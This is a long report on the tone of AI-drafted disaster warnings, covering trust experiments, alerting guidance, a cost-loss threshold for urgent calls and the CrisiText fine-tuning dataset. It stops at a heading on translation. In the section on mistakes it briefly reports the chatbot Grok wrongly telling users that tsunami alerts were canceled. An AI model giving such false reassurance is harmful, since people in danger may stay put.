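An experiment with smokers is more useful because it varied how frightening the messages were. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, had ChatGPT write threatening and humorous messages about the effects of smoking. They told some of the 480 participants that AI had created the campaign, and others that experts and creative writers had. Smokers found the AI less credible, but the stated source changed none of the other outcomes and made no clear difference to how people responded to threat or humor.

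This gives some reason to expect that findings about frightening messages from people also apply to those from an AI. But the messages did not significantly increase intentions to quit compared with an essay on tobacco plants, so an AI label had little persuasive effect to weaken.

### Warnings of physical danger

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes the experiments closest to the river town's situation, two online studies with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted disaster warnings from the government more than those from AI. When the two sources agreed, participants trusted the information more and were more inclined to protect themselves. A chat assistant that confirms the county's alert could therefore help a couple who are still checking whether they need to leave.

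However, part of the government's advantage probably comes from its authority, which a county keeps when it uses AI to draft an alert. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, researchers would have to compare two government warnings, one written by a person and one by AI.

An official name may also help less with people who distrust institutions. Researchers in Austin surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean about weather emergencies, government and AI, but had trouble recruiting them. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, the city had warned the team that some communities trust institutions less.

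The same team then ran emergency preparedness ads on Facebook in February 2025. The AI-written ads caused more concern, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. People often found the AI-written ads more credible, the opposite of the Kansas result. But Texas Connect doesn't report whether viewers knew who had written each ad, so the difference may come from the wording. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare.

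Tone can affect how people judge a speaker they know to be a chatbot. In *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 441 Black, Hispanic and white residents of Florida used chatbots that gave advice on preparing for hurricanes. Participants found the chatbot more credible when its tone was formal and friendlier when it was informal. Those who found it credible were more inclined to look for information, share it and prepare. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and its participants weren't facing a storm. Still, it gives a county some reason to prefer plain, formal wording to a chatty style.

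People may also distrust AI as a forecaster. In a survey of more than 6,000 British adults, about 80% said they would be confident making decisions based on conventional weather forecasts, but only about 40% said so of AI forecasts, according to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. A notice that AI helped with a flood alert could therefore make some residents doubt that the river is rising, even if the AI only tidied the wording.

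### Less trust, but similar intentions

A lower credibility score matters to the county mainly if it keeps people at home. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori tested whether lower credibility makes people less likely to follow health advice. They showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation to book a mammogram or start psychotherapy. The speaker was either a human professional or a realistic avatar of the same person, clearly identified as an AI. The averages are on a seven-point scale.

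| Rating | AI avatar | Human professional |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.08 | 5.73 |
| Accuracy | 5.25 | 5.64 |
| Intention to act | 4.82 | 4.72 |

The women trusted the avatar less but were about as willing to follow its advice. Sartore and Signori suggest that people pay more attention to the advice than to the speaker when their own health is at stake. This is plausible, and if it also applies to floods, people may follow an AI's flood warning even when they trust the speaker less. But Sartore and Signori included no low-stakes message for comparison. They also cite a 2026 study of cancer screening in which AI avatars did reduce people's intentions to get screened.

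The experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of compliance. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that true intention could be anywhere from about 0.3 points lower with the AI to 0.5 points higher. If an AI label led 1% of 5,000 residents to stay home, 50 more people would be in the flood, and an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

Larger collections of studies also show mixed results. Chang and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI speakers changed people's attitudes and behavior about as much as human speakers did, but had less effect on their intentions. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies, found that readers did not consistently judge news more harshly when they believed AI had written it. In most of the comparable studies, the label either had no effect on credibility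 or affected it only under certain conditions.

An AI label is therefore more likely to lower people's opinion of the speaker than to stop them from acting. But these studies mostly concern news, health and consumer choices, and none shows what people would do if a flood were coming at night.

### When the AI makes a mistake

Beaty reports that during the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been canceled. This false reassurance would have been unsafe in any tone, though a soothing one would have made it worse.

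In the Chinese experiments, when warnings from the government and AI conflicted, people tended to follow the more serious one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. This offers some hope that people would ignore a chatbot's false all-clear if they had also received a government warning. Someone who has only heard a rumor and asks a chatbot about it might still believe the all-clear.

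How a mistake affects later trust is less clear. In July 2025, researchers presented a plan to show 420 people a hurricane evacuation post from an AI or a person, with either the right shelter address or a wrong one that local people would recognize. They would then measure trust, emotions and willingness to follow the alert. They expected an AI's mistake to do more damage than a person's, but their conference abstract contains no results.

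Cameron Piercy, one of the Kansas researchers, gives a reasonable argument for that prediction, which is that "the public can't hang responsibility on a machine." If the county's alert sends families to the wrong school, an official can apologize, explain the error and change how the county checks its alerts. An apology signed by the software would leave people wondering who would fix the problem. The county should therefore sign its own alerts and corrections, even when AI drafts them.

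### When the AI says it is worried

A chat assistant might try to persuade a hesitant resident by writing "I'm really worried about you." People may not accept this claim of concern from an AI, though the same message could work from a neighbor because the neighbor knows the river and seems to care.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants received AI-written replies to emotional situations in their own lives, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. When they thought a person had written the replies, they rated them as more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. This difference came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the participant's feelings or caring about them. Participants also valued a supposedly human reply less when they suspected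 that AI had helped with it.

The last result could apply to county officials as well as chatbots. A mayor's heartfelt message may affect residents somewhat less if they suspect that software wrote the emotional part.

A newer pair of experiments found a weaker effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the label saying who wrote the advice made no significant difference, but the researchers excluded 288 of the 931 people recruited for failing to recall their instructions correctly, including who had supposedly written the advice. They then repeated the experiment with a reminder and an icon on every page.

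This time, people who thought an AI was the author gave lower ratings for overall quality (3.60 versus 3.91) and for whether the author seemed to share the reader's emotions or experiences (3.08 versus 3.41). The label didn't significantly change ratings of whether the author seemed to recognize how the reader felt or seemed to want to help, although the result for wanting to help only just missed the researchers' strict threshold. In both experiments, people rated the AI-written advice better overall than the human-written advice, whichever label it carried.

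Both teams found that people discount an AI that appears to share their feelings. They disagree more about whether people discount its apparent concern. People seem to discount an AI least when it shows that it has understood their fear. An assistant could therefore acknowledge the fear without claiming to share it, for example by writing, "That sounds frightening. The road is dry, and you can reach the high school in ten minutes."

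*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* makes a similar recommendation for medicine, arguing that a system can acknowledge distress without presenting itself as a clinician with feelings. But reactions vary. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user of a stress chatbot called its "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another found its message "kind" despite knowing it was automated.

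A message can be urgent without claiming a feeling. "Water will reach your street by 4 a.m. Leave now" is urgent because of the time and the instruction. Residents can check whether the river is rising, but not whether the software is worried. A synthetic voice can also sound urgent without saying it is afraid, and players in the burning-building game trusted the urgent voice agent more than the calm one.

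Claims of friendship carry a similar risk. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people had less trust in chatbots that claimed a personal relationship. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* found that such images could also backfire when people suspected they were artificial. A county that illustrated its flood alert with an AI-generated image of Mill Road under water might frighten some residents and lead others to think the flood was fake.

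### Whether and when to disclose

Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, measured the costs of both disclosing AI and hiding it. They showed 1,500 American adults real social media posts from the CDC about subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some posts carried a label attributing them to AI, and others carried no label or a statement that no AI was involved. Another group saw unlabeled posts and learned only afterward that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI without saying so. (As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts.)

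Labeling the posts from the start lowered their credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. People also answered fewer questions about the content correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as retaining 17% less information, but their statistical model estimates a 17% drop in the odds of answering each question correctly. Since people averaged about 6.3 correct answers out of 8, the loss was probably about a quarter of a question. Even a small loss could matter in a flood alert if the detail people missed was where to go.

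People who learned late that the speaker was an AI rated the CDC half a point less trustworthy than those who had known from the start. This difference combines the effect of AI with the effect of concealment, and people might have been just as annoyed to learn that the agency had hidden something else. It is still a strong argument against hiding the use of AI for a county that will need to warn the same residents again.

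Saying that people remain in charge might reduce the penalty, but the evidence conflicts. In *Building trust in AI during crises*, Cheng describes surveys in the United States and Britain in which clear disclosure increased trust in crisis messages, especially when the messages mentioned human oversight, but gives no figures. SciCommBites reports an experiment on vaccination arguments in which readers rated work by "experts and AI" about as low as work by AI alone. In Long and colleagues' experiment, the label "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI".

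A fuller explanation of AI's role may work better than a short label. Long and colleagues cite research in which the penalty disappeared once readers learned that AI had played only a limited role, such as improving clarity. In a 360-character alert, though, that explanation would take up space needed to describe the danger and tell people where to go.

The county could give the explanation before the flood season instead. A leaflet or web page might read: "We use AI to help draft and translate alerts. A duty officer checks every alert before we send it." The second sentence must be true, so the county could not use it for translations that go to the public unchecked. Where the law leaves the county a choice, this seems better than hiding the AI or labeling an alert sent at 2 a.m. However, none of these experiments tested an advance notice, and many residents would never read it.

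A chat assistant has more room to say that it is an AI and should do so at the start, but it probably shouldn't keep repeating it. *CompanionSim* found that people had less trust in the competence of chatbots that emphasized being AI, though it studied companionship rather than emergencies.

General warnings about AI errors can also reduce trust without helping people decide what to do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 500 participants detailed explanations of the risks of using chatbots for health information, and gave others only a standard disclaimer. The explanations lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

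A warning that an AI may be wrong is threat information, so it also needs efficacy information. If the AI only says "I can make mistakes," a frightened resident has another doubt and no guidance on how to deal with it. Adding "If my answer differs from the county's alert, follow the alert" provides that guidance.

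## Written rules for tone, and how to make them precise

Whoever deploys an AI speaker has to give it written instructions about tone. They could start from the rules that broadcasters, emergency agencies and AI companies already have. Most of these rules rest on expert judgment because the research has many gaps. They also tend to be vague in ways that an experienced announcer can handle but software can't.

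### What broadcasters and agencies ask for

Yokota quotes the 2025 edition of NHK's guidelines, which tells programs to avoid expressions that arouse fear, anxiety or displeasure, but also tells announcers to call for evacuation in a strong tone when a tsunami threatens. In practice the second rule is an exception to the first, and an official tsunami warning triggers it. Because such a warning was in effect during the Noto broadcast, the announcer didn't have to decide how frightened viewers ought to be.

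NHK has also graded its wording for slower hazards. *NHKアナウンサーの命を守る呼びかけ* (Iwano, 2022), a seminar talk by an NHK announcer, describes 38 calls for heavy rain, sorted into four phases. NHK published them with recordings in a synthetic voice so that towns could play them over loudspeakers or from vans. Yokota thought the recordings lacked urgency. If that is right, NHK graded only the words, and a specification also has to cover the voice.

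Japan's government grades evacuation notices too. Cabinet Office guidelines from March 2026 set three stages for floods and similar hazards: towns first tell people who need more time, such as older people, to leave, then order everyone at risk to leave, and finally tell people to save themselves however they can. For tsunamis, towns are normally supposed to start with the order for everyone at risk to leave, presumably because a milder first stage would delay their escape. Towns still responded so differently to recent tsunami warnings that the Cabinet Office and the fire agency reminded them of the guidelines in July 2026.

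American guidance covers content more than tone. *Alerting under Imminent Threat* (Kuligowski and Kimball, 2018), published by the US standards institute NIST, draws on reviews of 67 sources about sirens and other sounds and 47 about short messages. It recommends that every alert state its source, the hazard and its consequences, the location, the time and what to do. For tone, it suggests direct commands, capitals to attract attention, and words such as "urgent" and "critical" to show that the event is serious.

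They also recommend an order. A message of 280 characters should leave the instruction until last, but in one of 90 characters it should come right after the source. The river town's short alert began with the flood and left out the county. This version follows the recommended order and takes 82 characters:

> River County: Leave now for high school on Hill St. Flood east of Mill Rd by 4 am.

Kuligowski and Kimball kept a finding only if it agreed with theory and expert opinion, and when studies conflicted they favored those closest to accepted theory. This is a sensible way to write guidance, but the resulting guidance can't count as independent support for the theory.

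*Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels* (Sutton and Kuligowski, 2019) added the views of a panel of 17 people experienced in sending alerts. *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as five goals: attract attention, be easy to understand, be believable, be unambiguous and prompt protective action. The panel also wanted authorities to use alerts sparingly and to match the wording to how serious the event is.

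The most detailed American guidance is the Warning Lexicon, a collection of tested, ready-made wording for 48 hazards. In Whole Community News' *New tools help emergency managers craft the messages that may save your life* (2024), Sutton explains that the lexicon puts only the hazard's name and the first word of each instruction in capitals. Her team's eye-tracking research found that words in capitals took less effort to read and remember. Limiting capitals to the important words helps readers find them, because they would not stand out in a message written entirely in capitals.

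These American documents largely agree, but the same people worked on them. Kuligowski co-wrote two of them. Sutton co-wrote one, advised on another and led the team behind the Lexicon. The documents differ on whether to include links. Kuligowski and Kimball suggest adding one for people who want to know more, while the panel advises leaving links out, according to Gonella and colleagues' summary. A link might answer a resident's questions, but reading it might also delay the resident from acting.

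The CDC's manual, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, is written mainly for human spokespeople. Its six principles are to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. It also warns against reassuring people too much. An AI speaker can follow most of this, though it should acknowledge people's fear without claiming to share it. The manual is less helpful when being first conflicts with being right, which is the county's main problem at 2 a.m.

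Rules can also change when someone turns them into a prompt. The panel favored words that convey how serious an event is. Gonella and colleagues, who used the panel's guidance to create training data, told their model to avoid terms that might cause panic, including "dangerous" and "extreme". That instruction could make a model avoid the words the panel recommended. A county could prevent this by listing permitted words as well as banned ones.

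Written guidance does little if nobody has to follow it. Sutton (2025) told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that only 8.5% of the wireless alerts sent between 2012 and 2022 contained all five recommended elements. To use the federal alert system, a jurisdiction needs one person to take a two-hour online course and one to show they can send a test message, but it doesn't need a written policy. The FCC regulates phone companies and broadcasters, but its rules don't directly apply to the officials who write alerts.

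### What AI companies and the law require

AI companies' rules focus on honesty and manipulation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

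*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Suppose a resident east of Mill Road tells a chat assistant that she is staying because of her dog. Under this rule, the assistant should tell her how deep the water could get and help her work out how to bring the dog. It shouldn't exaggerate the depth to get her to leave, even if that would save her life.

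OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, so a county can't rely on the Model Spec to determine how urgent a reply about a flood should sound. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The county should include difficult cases, like the woman with the dog, in its own rules.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and forbids persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. Under these rules, Claude could write "Water deep enough to drown you at home" if the forecast supports it, but "You'll never forgive yourself if you stay" would probably break them. The rules are harder to apply to a synthetic voice, because the urgency may be accurate while a tremble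 in the voice falsely suggests a frightened speaker.

The European Union's AI Act would bind a town in Europe similar to River County, though not River County itself. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Even a frightening alert is very unlikely to break this rule if it is truthful and gets people out of the path of a flood.

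The Act's disclosure duties start on August 2, 2026. A chatbot must tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. An organization that publishes AI-written text to inform the public must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An alert checked by a duty officer therefore needs no label, but a translation that goes out unchecked probably does. Synthetic audio must also carry a machine-readable mark. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add this mark, so a town should ask its supplier which date applies.

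Towns would also have to tell residents when a warning imitates a real person's voice. Yokota suggests training a synthetic voice on a mayor or another trusted local figure, partly to protect announcers. In 2011 a Minamisanriku town employee died after staying at the microphone to urge others to evacuate. A cloned voice could keep broadcasting the warning after the speaker had left. But residents who obeyed because they thought the mayor was still at the microphone might feel deceived afterward, so the town should explain the voice before an emergency.

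### Four facts to enter before drafting

A rule like "Sound appropriately urgent" can't be checked, because two officials could read the same draft and disagree about whether it complies. Basing the tone on facts that someone has to enter first makes the rule checkable.

| Input | What the duty officer enters | River town at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worst harm that is reasonably likely | Deaths |
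| Certainty | The forecaster's probability that this harm will reach the named streets | 60% |
| Time left | Minutes until the harm arrives, and minutes a slow household needs | 120 and 75 |
| Available action | Something that people can do, with the time someone last checked it | Drive to the high school; road dry at 1:50 a.m. |

Software can fill in some of this information. Archived American alerts already carry labels for severity, such as "Extreme" and "Severe", and for urgency, such as "Immediate" and "Expected". Gonella and colleagues used these labels to select their alerts. But the labels don't give a percentage or show whether a road is open.

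The software should keep inputs such as likelihood and severity separate. If it averaged them into one score, it might give near-certain but minor flooding the same urgency as an unlikely but deadly flood.

Time left is the hardest to interpret. A National Academies report cites research that found tornado warnings work best 15 to just over 30 minutes ahead, and that people are less likely to act promptly when they have longer. The table therefore compares the time left with the time people need. Two hours is plenty for a couple with a car, but not for someone who has to wake three children and wait for a ride.

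If nobody has confirmed that an action is available, the model must not invent one. It should ask the officer and meanwhile offer a general instruction that experts approved in advance, such as going to the highest floor.

### Three levels of tone

| | Notice | Instruction | Strongest call |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | Harm is possible, but leaving isn't yet worthwhile | Leaving is worthwhile, and people have time to spare | People could die, the probability passes the threshold worked out below, and the time left is less than twice what a slow household needs |
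| Words | "May" and "could"; how to prepare | Direct instructions; "could" for the hazard but never for the instruction | The same facts in shorter sentences, with "now"; capitals for the hazard and the first words of the instruction |
| Voice | Ordinary | Ordinary speed, with stress on the place and time | Higher and more varied pitch at ordinary speed or slower, then a repeat |
| Approval | Duty officer | Duty officer | Two people named in advance |

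In the river town, people could die and 120 minutes is less than twice 75, so the county should consider the strongest call.

The level names are for staff, and the public should see "Leave now" instead of "Level 3". Sutton testified that many people in a study couldn't tell whether "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" meant preparing to leave or leaving at once.

Software can check the wording fairly easily. It can reject a draft that lacks one of the five recommended elements, puts "consider" in front of an instruction, or uses capitals for a whole sentence. The voice is harder to check, but Yokota offers a possible measure. He estimated the *accent energy* of the Noto broadcasts, meaning roughly how often and how strongly the announcer's pitch rose on particular words. It was 1.78 times as high in the tsunami warning as in the earthquake bulletin. A county could require its strongest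 recording to score at least 1.5 times as high as its ordinary one. That threshold would be a guess based on one announcer speaking Japanese, and it would need testing with local listeners.

Notices might eventually sound milder on phones too. Sutton reports that the FCC has approved alerts without the usual alarm sound, but it was unclear when phones would fully support them.

For a chat assistant, the level should determine the instruction but leave some freedom in the tone. If the county has told everyone east of Mill Road to leave, the assistant should tell every user there to leave. It can say so gently to someone who is already terrified and more sharply to someone who is making jokes.

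### One flood message, written three ways

The first version is flat:

> River County Emergency Management: Flooding is expected east of Mill Road by 4 a.m., with water about 5 feet deep. Residents are asked to go to the high school on Hill Street, which is on high ground. The road is dry. Rides are available at 555-0100.

The second is urgent and includes instructions:

> River County Emergency Management: FLOOD east of Mill Road by 4 a.m. Water could be 5 feet deep, enough to drown you at home. LEAVE NOW for the high school on Hill Street. It is on high ground. The road is dry. For a ride, call 555-0100.

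The third is urgent but has no usable instructions:

> River County Emergency Management: FLOOD east of Mill Road by 4 a.m. Water could be 5 feet deep, enough to drown you at home. THIS IS AN EMERGENCY. Your life is in danger. Act immediately!

All three fit within 360 characters, at 250, 237 and 188. The flat version contains nearly everything a resident needs, but its tone would suit a town with a day to prepare. The phrase "are asked to go" sounds optional and gives no reason to go before 3:45.

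The third version is the most worrying, because a hurried official or a chatbot told to "make it urgent" could easily produce it. On its own, "Act immediately!" gives people no information about where to go, which was also the fault of "seek immediate shelter" in Hawaii's false missile alert. Yet it looks like an instruction, and Kuligowski and Kimball list the similar "Take action now!" among phrases that can convey what to do. A checker should therefore look for a named action and place, not just an imperative verb.

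Witte's model predicts that the second version will get the most people to leave. The experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately are consistent with that prediction, but nobody has sent these three messages to people facing a real flood.

### Who approves the strongest call, and when it ends

The false missile alert in Hawaii is a good reason to require two people to approve the strongest call. But people can die if the second person is asleep and the call is delayed. The county could let the duty officer send the call alone after trying to reach the second person for five minutes. For an earthquake, even five seconds is too long, so officials have to approve the text, the voice and the trigger beforehand.

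The AI may recommend a level, but it shouldn't raise a public message to the strongest call, or lower it from there, without an official's approval. An exception makes sense in private conversations. If someone tells a chat assistant that water is coming under the door, the assistant should immediately tell them to get to a higher floor and call 911, without waiting for approval.

The strongest call should expire after an hour unless an officer renews it, so that a forgotten recording doesn't play all night. Expiry must not sound like an all-clear, so the system should keep giving the last instruction in an ordinary voice until someone has checked the river. An assistant can also drop the urgent tone once a resident says they have reached the high school, because they have already followed the instruction.

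In 2018 Kuligowski and Kimball listed the all-clear as an unanswered question. Officials at a workshop on sirens discussed never using them for the all-clear, since people would probably be sheltering indoors, but didn't reach a consensus. Words are safer, because a resident could easily mistake a second siren for a warning of another flood. The later experiment in Portland supports saying plainly that the danger is over and what people can now do.

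Some of these rules have much better support than others:

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name a specific action and place | Good evidence, from wording experiments and staged evacuations |
| Raise the pitch but not the speed | Some evidence, from listening tests that didn't measure evacuation |
| Don't claim that the AI is afraid | Some evidence, from ratings of chatbots outside emergencies |
| Send a clear message when the danger is over | One experiment with imaginary emergencies |
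| Use three levels | Design judgment |
| Use the strongest call when time left is less than twice the time needed | Design judgment |
| Require two approvals, with a five-minute limit | Design judgment |
| Let the strongest call expire after an hour | Design judgment |

### How likely the flood has to be

The county still has to decide how probable the harm must be before it uses its strongest call. Weather forecasters approach this question with a simple *cost-loss rule*. Let C be the cost to a household of leaving, which covers the lost night and the small risk of a crash. Let L be its loss if it stays and the streets flood, counting only the harm that leaving would have prevented. A household that stays loses nothing if the streets stay dry, so if the probability of harm is p, the average loss from staying is p × L. Leaving is better when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is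 greater than C/L.

If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Tonight's 60% is far above it. But if a county warned people every time the probability was exactly 2%, residents would notice that 49 out of 50 warnings were false alarms.

Lost trust therefore belongs in the cost. Suppose that after a needless call, an extra 2% of households ignore the next real warning. Each of them loses 50, which averages out at 1 for every household in the area. C rises from 1 to 2, and the threshold doubles to 4%. If 10% ignored the next warning, C would be 6 and the threshold 12%. (These figures assume that another flood is certain to come. They are also slightly too high, because the county loses this trust only when the streets stay dry. The exact answer in the first case is 3.9%.)

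This still isn't quite the county's choice, since it could order people out in an ordinary tone. The strongest call has to justify itself by what it adds. Imagine 1,000 households, of which 600 would leave after a plain instruction and 650 after the strongest call. The 50 extra households pay 50 between them to leave, and save 2,500 if the flood comes. If it doesn't, suppose that 20 more households ignore the next real warning than would have done so after a needless plain instruction. That costs 1,000. The strongest call is worthwhile when

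2,500p > 50 + 1,000(1 − p),

which means when p is above 30%. If the call persuaded 200 extra households instead of 50, the threshold would fall to about 11%. With no loss of trust it would be 2% in both cases.

The arithmetic is sound, but all the numbers are invented, and researchers haven't measured the two that matter most: how many more people leave home when the tone is urgent, and how many fewer respond next time because a false alarm was urgent. Until they do, it seems reasonable to set a high threshold for the strongest tone and a low one for the instruction to leave, both of which the river town's 60% passes.

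Residents also lose trust in a county whose warning was too mild before a deadly flood, which adds to L and lowers the threshold. C also differs between people. Moving frail patients out of a nursing home at night can kill some of them, so the county should work out a separate threshold for the home and phone its manager, who needs details that don't fit in a public alert. Elected officials should choose the values of C and L before the flood season, because a model can do the division but has no authority to decide how much a night's sleep or residents' trust is worth.

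## Training models to control tone

A county can include its rules for tone in the prompt with every request, or it can train a model to follow them without those instructions. Researchers have tried this training with written warnings and with a synthetic voice. In both cases the model largely learned the tone its developers wanted, but nobody tested how people in danger would respond.

### Building CrisiText

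Gonella and colleagues built CrisiText, a dataset of more than 400,000 warning messages, from the expert panel's guidance. They started with descriptions of nearly 18,000 emergencies of 13 types, taken mainly from archived American alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. The archived earthquake alerts were mostly tests, so the researchers had a model invent 100 earthquakes.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then split each emergency's description into about six events, in order. For each event, the same model used tone rules and FEMA's official advice for that hazard to write a good message of up to 300 characters. It also wrote three deliberately bad versions. These examples concern ground in western Washington soaked by heavy rain.

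| Version | Tone | Advice | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Calm | Correct | "avoid driving unless absolutely necessary" |
| Bad tone | Sensational | Correct | "Western Washington is in grave danger" |
| Bad advice | Calm | Flawed | "prepare driving away if you see a flood approaching" |
| Both bad | Sensational | Flawed | "consider using towels to absorb excess water" |

Two experts in crisis communication reviewed 1,000 of the roughly 100,000 good messages. They found wrong advice in five and made small corrections to 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". This is a low error rate for machine-written text, but if it holds for the whole set, about 500 of the good messages contain wrong advice.

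### Imitation and preference training

The researchers used the messages to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to write the matching good message when given a list of events. Preference training also gave it a bad message to avoid.

Both methods work by reducing a number called the loss. ORPO, the preference method they used, adds a second part to it:

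loss = L_SFT + λ × L_OR

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to write the good message. L_OR equals −ln(r/(1 + r)), where r is the model's odds of writing the good message divided by its odds of writing the bad one. L_OR is 0.69 when the odds are equal and 0.29 when the good message has three times the odds of the bad one. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much L_OR counts.

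Preference training added very little. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on automatic measures of overlap with the good messages. When a larger Llama model compared the two methods' messages, it chose the preference-trained model's tone about half the time. This was true even when the rejected messages were the sensational ones, which should have taught the most about tone. Perhaps they were so exaggerated that the model had already learned to avoid them from the good examples alone.

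Fine-tuning greatly improved the form of the messages. A model without fine-tuning that received the rules in its prompt wrote messages averaging 391 characters, too long for a phone alert, while the fine-tuned versions averaged about 265. Showing the model its earlier messages from the same emergency kept the style consistent from one update to the next. But Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and a current model could probably follow a length limit and a rule about tone from the prompt alone.

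The researchers also trained models on two types of emergency and tested them on a third. Without official advice for the new hazard, the models described the threat about as well as they did with it, but their instructions to the public were worse. The way a model learns to describe danger therefore seems to carry over to hazards it wasn't trained on. This is useful if the model has learned a suitable tone, but one that learned to describe floods too mildly could also play down a chemical leak.

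### A calm tone at every level of danger

The prompt banned words that might cause panic in messages about both minor river flooding and hurricanes. The researchers did not give the archive's severity labels to the model that wrote the messages, so it had to infer the danger from the events. The prompt also gave it no permission to sound more urgent when the danger was greater.

The expert panel favored words that convey how serious an event is, and it didn't ask for this ban. The researchers' summary of the panel's guidance doesn't mention panic, so they appear to have added the ban themselves. Their prompt also left out two of the panel's five basic elements, the sender's name and (except for future events) the time. A model trained on these messages might leave a sender's name, such as "River County", out of an alert unless instructed to include it.

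The rule is partly justified. Many of the emergencies were attacks, and an early message that uses the word "terrorist" may be wrong as well as frightening. Without guidance, the untrained model also tended to use sensational language. But these are reasons to stick to confirmed facts, and a county can do that and still describe a flood as deadly when it is.

The rule also appears to have removed facts. In a test about a bomb attack on a tax office in Aix-en-Provence, France, two untrained versions of the model wrote that there had been a bomb attack, but the best fine-tuned version wrote that "an incident has taken place". This was probably because the training prompt also banned naming the type of weapon. The police also used the word "incident" on Oxford Street, when they didn't yet know what had happened, but the model had the facts.

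One of the good messages has a similar fault. The source called the hurricane surge life-threatening, and earlier events named three Florida cities, but the message names none of the cities and doesn't say that people could die. It is still fairly urgent. It says that "storm surge threats are on the rise", gives the depth and tells people to move to high ground immediately.

### Why the judges preferred calm messages

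People who compared the good messages with the bad ones strongly preferred the good ones, and on tone they chose the good message over the sensational one about 97% of the time. But the researchers had told them to pick the clearest message with the most suitable wording "while inducing the least amount of panic". The model that served as a judge was similarly told to favor calm, neutral language. These choices show that the good messages were calmer, as the researchers intended, but not that calmer messages were better.

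The judges may not have been rating tone alone. When people compared the good message with one that had a calm tone but flawed advice, they still preferred the good message's tone 87% of the time. If they had separated tone from advice, the result should have been closer to 50%. Also, most of the pairs that the crowd workers rated were about attacks or explosions, and none were about floods.

CrisiText also has no bad messages that are too mild. Two of the three bad versions are sensational, and the third is as calm as the good one. Training on it can therefore teach a model to avoid warnings that are too alarming, but not ones that are too mild.

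This matters more for the project's editing tool, which the researchers trained to turn bad messages into good ones. The judge preferred the tool's version on tone 94% of the time. But if a duty officer wrote "FLOOD. LEAVE NOW", the tool might mistake the urgency for a fault and soften it. The county would need to test for that before using the tool on its strongest warnings.

In the published version of the paper, Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to analyze factual accuracy or the harm a misleading warning could do. They say that such models should assist experts rather than replace them. Expert involvement would help with the tone only if the experts are willing to make a draft more urgent as well as less urgent.

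### Examples that teach both errors

A better training set would give the model the tone level that the county has chosen and include mistakes in both directions. For the three levels in the county's written rules, it might contain comparisons like these:

| Level | Preferred | Rejected | Fault in the rejected message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The river could flood streets east of Mill Road tomorrow night. Decide now where you would go. | FLOOD east of Mill Road tomorrow night. LEAVE NOW. | Too alarming |
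| Strongest call | FLOOD east of Mill Road by 4 a.m. LEAVE NOW for the high school on Hill Street. | Flooding is expected east of Mill Road by 4 a.m. Residents are asked to go to the high school on Hill Street. | Too mild |
| Strongest call | FLOOD east of Mill Road by 4 a.m. LEAVE NOW for the high school on Hill Street. | FLOOD east of Mill Road by 4 a.m. Act immediately! | Urgent, but doesn't tell people where to go |

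The second row keeps the facts the same and changes only the tone, so the model can't identify the preferred message from missing information. Preference training might also be more useful here than it was for CrisiText, because the rejected messages are plausible. No one has tested this design, and the people who choose the preferred messages would still rely on judgment about which tone gets people to leave.

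### The same warnings in five languages

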